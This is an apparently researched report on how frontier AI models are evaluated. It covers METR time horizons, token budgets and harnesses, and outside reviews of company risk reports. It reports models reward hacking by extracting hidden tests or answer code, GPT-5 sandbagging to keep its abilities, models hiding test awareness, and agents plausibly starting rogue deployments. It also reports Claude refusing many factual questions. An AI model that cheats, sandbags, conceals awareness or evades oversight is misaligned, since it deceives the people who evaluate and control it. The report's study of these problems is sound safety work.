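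2. It pays professionals in these fields to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates or on timings from quality checks.
3. It tries the model on a small separate set of tasks and chooses a suitable harness.
4. It runs the model six times on each task in the main set, within limits on tokens and time, and checks whether the successes are genuine.
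5. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time, which amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is only 30 minutes.

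A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though models usually finish much faster. The model's even chance of success applies across such tasks rather than to each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

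METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest of these tasks take a person about a day, so the fitted curve for the strongest models depends on a few tasks near that length.

### How cheating changed the estimates

Reward hacking means getting credit through a shortcut in the task or its scoring, without doing the work the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives GPT-5.4 as an example. The model's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers at METR then found that some of these successes came from reward hacking, and removing them lowered the estimate to about six hours.

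GPT-5.6 Sol made the problem much worse. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested on the same basic harness. In one task the model uncovered information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
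|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Seven months earlier, METR had estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

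A simplified example shows how much the scoring rule matters. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four cheating attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With β at 1, those rates imply horizons of about 7, 16 and 37 hours. METR's real estimates use tasks of many lengths, but excluding Sol's cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

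METR's standard rule makes sense for measuring how often a user would get the work they asked for. It is less suitable for ruling out a dangerous capability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting every shortcut as a success, however, can overstate what the model can do. A cautious reader therefore couldn't treat 11.3 hours as an upper limit, but had no good reason to believe 270 hours either. Repairing the tasks would help, as it did with SWE-bench. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

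METR still concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Its own measurement therefore added little to the conclusion that mattered most for OpenAI's safety framework.

The results are also a weak guide to progress between models. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.4's time horizon is about six hours and Sol's is 11.3 hours, but Sol's confidence interval starts at five hours, below GPT-5.4's estimate. METR lists GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

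### A fixed harness or the strongest set-up

In its playbook, OpenAI recommends that evaluators choose a harness based on the claim they want to test. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use one harness or a fixed set of harnesses for both. To measure what a model can do, they should use the strongest credible set-up that a skilled user would have. For tests of safeguards, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

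The playbook cites METR's time horizons as a good use of a fixed set-up, but keeping a set-up fixed takes work. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and software in January, it had to re-estimate older models' time horizons to keep the comparison fair. It re-estimated 14 of 33 models. Of the others, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

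A shared harness can also put one model at a disadvantage. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's hacking scenarios when the harness used compaction, which preserves important information from earlier work as a task gets longer. A test without compaction would have underestimated the model's ability. OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI as a shared harness for coding agents. That may favour OpenAI's models if they have had more training with it, just as HELM's uniform prompts put Claude at a disadvantage.

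When each model is tested with its strongest set-up, a higher score may come from a better harness, as probably happened with o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified. A company that wants to track progress and also check a capability threshold needs to run tests with the same set-up for every model as well as tests with the strongest set-up for each.

### What a larger budget reveals

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking on its own cyber ranges, which are similar to OpenAI's. OpenAI reports that raising the token budget on AISI's ranges from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. A score measured while performance is still rising is a lower bound on what the model can do, and OpenAI advises evaluators to label it as one.

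One AISI range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. GPT-5.4 never completed it. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, no tested model has finished this range with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had set the limit at 10 million, it would have seen GPT-5.5 fail every attempt and might have concluded that the model couldn't complete the attack.

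At a success rate of one in ten, an attacker would need ten attempts on average, or up to a billion tokens. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. The number of attempts also affects scores on shorter tasks, such as AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with one attempt per task and 90.5% with five.

These results still provide little evidence about well-defended targets. AISI acknowledges that the ranges imitate small networks without active defenders and that the model starts with access to the network. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts.

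More tokens help more on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) from AISI, Oxford and Harvard raised the token budgets on five benchmarks outside hacking. They used the same harness for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
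|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench, command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench, medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The published budgets for the programming benchmarks were already large, so the small gains on them don't show that budgets are unimportant for programming. The team used only one harness, and a different one might have brought larger gains.

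Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Tests with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the progress from one model to the next. This is a particular problem when a company argues that a new model is only slightly more capable than its predecessor.

Token limits also affect time horizons. The Decoder reports that AISI's estimate for the leading models rises from about two hours to 14 when the budget grows from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Tasks that take people longer also take models many more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers explain that without the limit, success rates would be too high for a reliable estimate, so they would also need harder tasks.

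An evaluator can also give a model too much help. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and, in one condition, told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. But someone who needs an expert answer to a scientific question often can't check it, so the higher score would overstate how much the model could help them.

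### Academic budgets

Academic researchers often use a fixed harness so they can tell what caused a difference in scores. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap reusable tools, gives this reason for running every model through the same open-source harness. A fixed set-up is also easier for other researchers to repeat.

A release decision depends on what people could later do with the model, using any harness and as much money as they are willing to spend. A university group can publish a sound comparison of two models on a modest budget, but a company can't use that result to show that neither model is dangerous.

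Cost also limits academic tests. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which running the most expensive model once on SWE-bench Multimodal, a programming benchmark that includes images, cost more than $2,200. Running each task six times, as METR does, would cost more than $13,000 for one model in one harness. Researchers who can't afford this have to use fewer tasks, fewer repeats, shorter runs or cheaper models.

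*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave each agent five separate sessions on each of fourteen problems, with 100 million tokens per session, as much as AISI allows on its ranges. That adds up to 7 billion tokens per agent. The researchers chose the number of problems to fit their computing budget. They could follow each agent for a long time, but only on a small sample of the tasks it might have to do.

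Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, instead spread their budget over many short runs. They tested 432 combinations of model, instructions, time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes) and other settings on each of four scientific tasks. They used compressed versions of openly available Qwen models because their resources were limited.

They found that giving an agent more instructions on how to do the task helped more than giving it extra time or using a larger model. This is useful for setting up an agent, but it may not hold for longer runs. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. A stronger model with a day to work might find the missing information itself, but the tests were limited to 20 minutes and so couldn't check this.

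Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variation in scores came from chance differences between runs of the same set-up, so comparing set-ups on one run each is unreliable. If that share held elsewhere, averaging six runs of each set-up would reduce it to about 16%, though the extra runs would cost more.

### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

Larger budgets and better harnesses can't correct for a model that does badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. A model might sandbag to avoid losing an ability or to get past a safety check. The European Union's code of practice requires companies to use elicitation methods that minimise this risk, according to Apollo Research (2026).

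Apollo Research had already reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to keep its abilities so that it could pursue a long-term goal.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it a reason to score badly. The scenario implied that a high score might lead the model's developer to remove an ability or block its release. Apollo compared the model's answers with those it gave without this incentive. A much lower score with the incentive would have been strong evidence of sandbagging.

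GPT-5.5 answered correctly 99.6% of the time in the main test, even though it had an incentive to score below 50%. However, Apollo examined the model's written reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of samples, compared with 0% in the version without the incentive. In some samples, the model identified the task as a test for sandbagging or deception.

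The correct answers show that the model had the ability Apollo was measuring. They are weaker evidence about whether it would sandbag if it believed the situation was real, because it may have answered honestly when it suspected a test. In the comparison without the incentive, the model showed signs of this suspicion 0% of the time, which suggests that the incentive led it to suspect a test.

The model gave wrong answers in 0.4% of all samples. Even if every error came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of test awareness, more than 99% of the answers in that group were correct. Visible suspicion therefore can't explain the good result by itself. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so this doesn't rule out hidden awareness.

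The same problem makes improvements hard to interpret. Across Apollo's tests, 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples showed awareness of being tested, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. The news site Forkast reports a lower rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Apollo's warning that the model might be less aware or its awareness might be less visible. Forkast concludes that Sol has learned to hide its awareness, citing evidence that it reasons more often about how its work will be graded. But a model can think about grading without knowing that it is in a safety test, so this evidence doesn't settle the question. On its page *Scheming research*, Apollo Research reports no evidence that Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

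METR takes a similar view of cheating. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

Apollo said it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment and gave the model's strong evaluation awareness as a reason, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post that quotes the model's system card.

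### Academic measurements of evaluation awareness

Researchers outside the companies have tried to measure how well models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models taking tests, including tests that companies report in system cards, and 333 records of real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked, for example, whether each conversation served a practical task or measured the model's performance. The team worked at LASR Labs (an AI safety research programme), the University of Pennsylvania and AISI.

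The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5.4 scored 0.83, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use about 83% of the time. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google model families.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on how well a model would recognise tests without prompting, because they asked the models directly. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations came from public sources and may differ from the ones a company sees.

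Small choices in the method affected the results. Using one fixed set of questions for every model could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Which model had produced a real conversation also explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. Li and colleagues therefore chose the questions separately for each model and partly corrected for the source of the conversations.

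*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on internal signals could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. This method doesn't require asking the model whether it is being tested, but outsiders can't use it on closed models like GPT-5.5. The classifier's result also doesn't show that the distinction affects the model's behavior.

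System cards report evaluation awareness, but mostly with measures other than the detection scores used in academic research. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's section on sandbagging gives Apollo's counts of suspicion in the model's reasoning but no detection score. Such scores were already available from an earlier benchmark that Needham and colleagues, including Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, published in 2025. Li and colleagues note that researchers have since used similar questions in alignment tests before release.

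Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that visible awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* points out that company reports use different metrics, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies.

Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish a detection score beside each safety result. Readers could then see when a test is easy to recognise, but not whether recognition changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic has investigated this by altering the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested, and found that safety-related behaviour changed. For a closed model, only people with access to its internals, such as the developer, can run that experiment.

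## Outside testing and review before release

Outsiders can test an unreleased model, or read a developer's unpublished evidence about it, only with the developer's permission. METR has partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models since 2023. In October 2025 it also began to review Anthropic's written arguments about risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in each of its first three reviews, but in the third it found that Anthropic's own evidence was too weak to establish that conclusion. All three reviews came out after Anthropic had released the models.

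### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report, a company estimates a level of risk and argues for that estimate from evidence. Anthropic wrote its first one, on sabotage (harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative), as practice for obligations it might later take on under its safety framework. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible.

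For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without redactions and received further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. It agreed that the risk was low and thought the redactions were justified on balance. Its main objections concerned Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that this didn't cover simple reasoning, such as noticing a test, and that the model could in theory act on bad goals almost by instinct without Anthropic's tests revealing it. METR considered this unlikely in a model this limited. Anthropic revised the report several times during the review. But METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it warned that its methods wouldn't hold up against a developer who tried to game the process.

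Anthropic made the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests of its behaviour, which would weaken the results. Apollo Research had the same worry. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and it suspected there was more. METR (2026) also reviewed the revised report that Anthropic sent on 3 March and listed how its two reviews differed.

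METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence nobody has when deciding whether to release a model.

The third review depended even more on evidence from after the release. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It treated AI research as an early proxy for the other fields. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) drew on the survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, an internal review and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress.

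METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and because nobody had credibly reported it doing so in months of public use. METR also thought Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out full automation, because progress could speed up enormously without it if AI agents ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

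The review took nine weeks from the day METR received the confidential material to publication, less than half the twenty weeks NeurIPS needed in 2026. It was still too slow to keep up with Anthropic. METR's conclusion covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic already had a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview.

### A survey of 16 employees

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven of the 16 employees chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

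Four of the five had indeed changed their view to "unlikely". The fifth had never answered the question directly, and METR objected to counting that person as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out of its description of the question. METR therefore dropped two objections from an updated version of its review, but it also published the original and recommended reading that version.

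Neither correction addresses the biggest weakness, which is that the lowest answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. If the employees had all put the chance at 30%, all 16 would have picked "unlikely", even though 30% isn't very low. More respondents wouldn't have helped. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The follow-up was also one-sided, since it checked only the worrying answers. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries to go by, and it rated the problem as minor. But a one-sided check can bias a survey even without pressure. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, in the reassuring direction, and nobody went back to ask them. The wording could have pushed people in that direction too, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect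 to see in the next 3 months".

METR's deeper objection is that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In its 2025 randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

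The programmers overrated AI, which is good evidence against trusting self-reports but doesn't suggest that Anthropic's staff underrated their model. If Anthropic's employees also overrated AI, their opinion that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a junior colleague would be more convincing. But they may not have made the same error, because the programmers were judging work they had just done, while the employees had to forecast what a model could do with tools nobody had built yet. METR was especially doubtful that people could judge the limits of a model they hadn't used much.

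The trial is also dated. METR (2026) reported that newer data suggest a speed-up, but that its method has become unreliable, partly because programmers no longer want to work without AI. METR still uses surveys. In one on AI use in spring 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed of people's work and the value of what they produced. It called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. Surveys are cheap, and some questions are hard to study any other way.

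Counting the code that researchers produce avoids relying on their opinions, but it could exaggerate the gain from AI. METR's (2026) note on Anthropic's researchers lists several ways this could happen. AI might use more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. It might also speed people up more than twentyfold on code that is only 5–20% as valuable as their normal work, and that nobody would have bothered to write before.

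Even when researchers really do become more productive, research as a whole speeds up by less, because experiments also need computing power. The note gives a rough guess that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive for research to go twice as fast.

### METR's assessment of August to October 2026

METR had recommended that Anthropic track other signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently its methods use computing power. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined this kind of data itself. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

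METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes two ranges from the findings. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the real speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The second range is wider, which makes sense because the benchmarks may be a poor measure of progress.

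METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI, though it thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

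Staff opinion was again hard to use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people who worked with the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. In an earlier note, METR guessed that 3.5 times the productivity would mean twice the research speed. If the relationship follows a power law, 12 times the productivity would mean about four times the speed, which is twice METR's estimate. The poll was informal and covered only users of the strongest model, so the two figures may not conflict. But METR also described the surveys and interviews as consistent with a doubling, and evidence that fits such different answers gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

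The data also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public risk report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the real figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

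In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" may have been literally true, but readers would hardly have guessed that Anthropic's own estimate was so close to two. Only someone who had read both versions of the report could have caught the difference in wording, so this is a clear case of the public learning something useful through outside access.

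METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public can't check it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

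That is a serious reason, since METR is also worried about the speed of progress. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. A second group of reviewers could help most with ambiguous evidence like this.

### One exercise with four companies

METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in February and March 2026, and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored the models.

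METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months.

The exercise wasn't tied to any release. METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, because companies use them internally first. A test just before release comes too late to address that risk. On this view, inspecting a company regularly makes more sense than checking each product.

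The four companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still redact or anonymise their confidential information, and METR mentioned such changes only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked the findings, the published report might have looked the same.

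METR was unusually frank about its compromises. It wrote that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the rules and its judgement on details. It pushed back on relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. Leaving out weak claims is usually good practice, but readers can't tell whether METR would have judged flattering claims as strictly.

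### Comparison with peer review

| | Conference or journal peer review | METR's review of May 2026 | METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | An editor or programme committee | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Who pays | Usually nobody | METR's donors; it takes no fee from AI companies | The same |
| Access to evidence | The paper, and sometimes code and data | The report, confidential documents and written answers | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment staff can see, with some exclusions |
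| Timing | Before formal publication, though often after a preprint | About three months after the model's release | Continuing access |
| Publication of the review | Often confidential; some conferences publish reviews | Public, but Anthropic could have vetoed it | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Power to reject | The editor can refuse the paper | None over the release | None announced |

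METR had access to more evidence than a conference reviewer, who gets a finished paper and a few weeks to read it. It could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and ask for documents that nobody else outside the company had seen. This is how it discovered the missing survey answer, which an ordinary reviewer could not have noticed.

The power to reject matters most in a case like the third review, where METR thought the conclusion was right but the argument for it was inadequate. A journal editor would send such a paper back and not publish it until its argument was fixed. But Opus 4.6 had already been on the market for three months, so METR could only publish its criticism and hope that Anthropic would do better next time.

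A veto over publication can distort the record even if a company never uses it, because the public sees only the reviews that the company allows. Anthropic reduced this problem in the spring of 2026 by letting METR announce that its review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never been published. Academic reviewers can criticise a paper without damaging a relationship because the authors usually don't know who they are, whereas METR's reviewers work repeatedly with the same Anthropic staff.

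A company could let someone else choose its reviewer without giving up confidentiality. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. In August 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one, and recommended that it do so next time.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, which was the closest thing to a review by peers. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered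 more of them and made more mistakes.

Rival companies have the skills and computing power to test each other's models. They also have an interest in the outcome, but Anthropic praised OpenAI's o3, which suggests that this interest didn't determine what it published. All the models were already on sale, so the exercise couldn't affect whether either company released them.

### Access levels and legal requirements

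"Access" can mean very different things, which makes it hard to compare one outside test with another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. They then define three levels from the first two:

- **AL1:** The evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, but gets minimal information about it.
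- **AL2:** The evaluator can see or control some of the model's inner workings and gets substantial information.
- **AL3:** The evaluator has full access to the inner workings and comprehensive information.

Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. An evaluator limited to AL1 can't easily tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or from safeguards that an attacker could remove. But more access increases the risk of leaks and takes more of the company's time.

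METR's work with the four companies was probably closest to AL2, since METR saw the models' unedited reasoning and a lot of confidential information. Its team inside Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into any level, because it gets far more information than most evaluators but Anthropic withholds the models' architecture. In a case like this, describing the model access, information and time separately is more useful than giving a single level.

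Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one it has already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate access" but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

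The first exception saves effort on minor updates, but it can carry old errors forward, as Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 could. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose, when they release a new frontier model, the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

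### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

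The two sides then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. A source in a later Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

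Anthropic announced its arrangement with the independent evaluator METR on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide.

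Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier for now and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

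Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions fairly well. Operational independence is harder for any evaluator that needs the company's permission to do its work. METR admitted in its report on the four companies how much it relies on their goodwill.

A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR's *Updates* page dates their report to 22 October. The job was narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR because it had a fixed subject and a short deadline.

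Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that access will achieve much by itself. She considers auditing and verification valuable, but thinks the science behind them is less developed than the discussion suggests. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Even for an evaluator working inside Anthropic, a good score on a test of behaviour might only mean that the model learned during training to do well on such tests.

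METR has begun to propose methods in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which sets out how to analyse a company's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. But Cotra thinks standards can't develop if the public has to rely on expert judgement it can't inspect, and giving reviewers deeper access may make their judgement harder to inspect. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's May review, which relied mostly on summaries and survey questions, but by November METR had seen far more and most of its best evidence stayed secret.

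The November assessment supports her point about the science, because METR and Anthropic looked at the same data and were both unsure what it meant. Comparing the private and public versions of the August risk report was much easier, since METR needed permission to read both but no new science.

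## Whether companies use outside research and answer its findings

An outside evaluator can publish a criticism, but the company usually has no duty to answer it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard's Belfer Center, November 2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues counted how often companies had publicly acted on what outsiders found. They could document a proportionate response to only about one serious finding in seven.

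### Public responses to 179 findings

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the contents down:

- The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
- Of these, 211 were adverse. Such a finding had to come from empirical work, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible safety hazard as companies' own safety frameworks define one.
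- Of the adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- For 154 of the 179, or 86.0%, they found no qualifying response from the company. That leaves 25 with one.

Defining hazards by the companies' frameworks was fair, because a company can hardly object that it never considered those hazards important. But this definition probably excluded many findings on subjects such as bias, which the frameworks mostly don't cover.

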